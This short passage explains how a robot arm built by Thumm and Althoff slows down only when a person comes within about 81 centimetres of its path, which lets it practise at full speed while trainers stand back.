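Much of that slowdown can be avoided if people keep their distance while the robot practises. Even if the designers assume that a hand can move at 3.6 metres per second, Thumm and Althoff's arm has to slow down only when someone is within about 81 centimetres of its path. If the trainer steps well back after each reset, the arm can practise at full speed without the designers having to assume slower hands.
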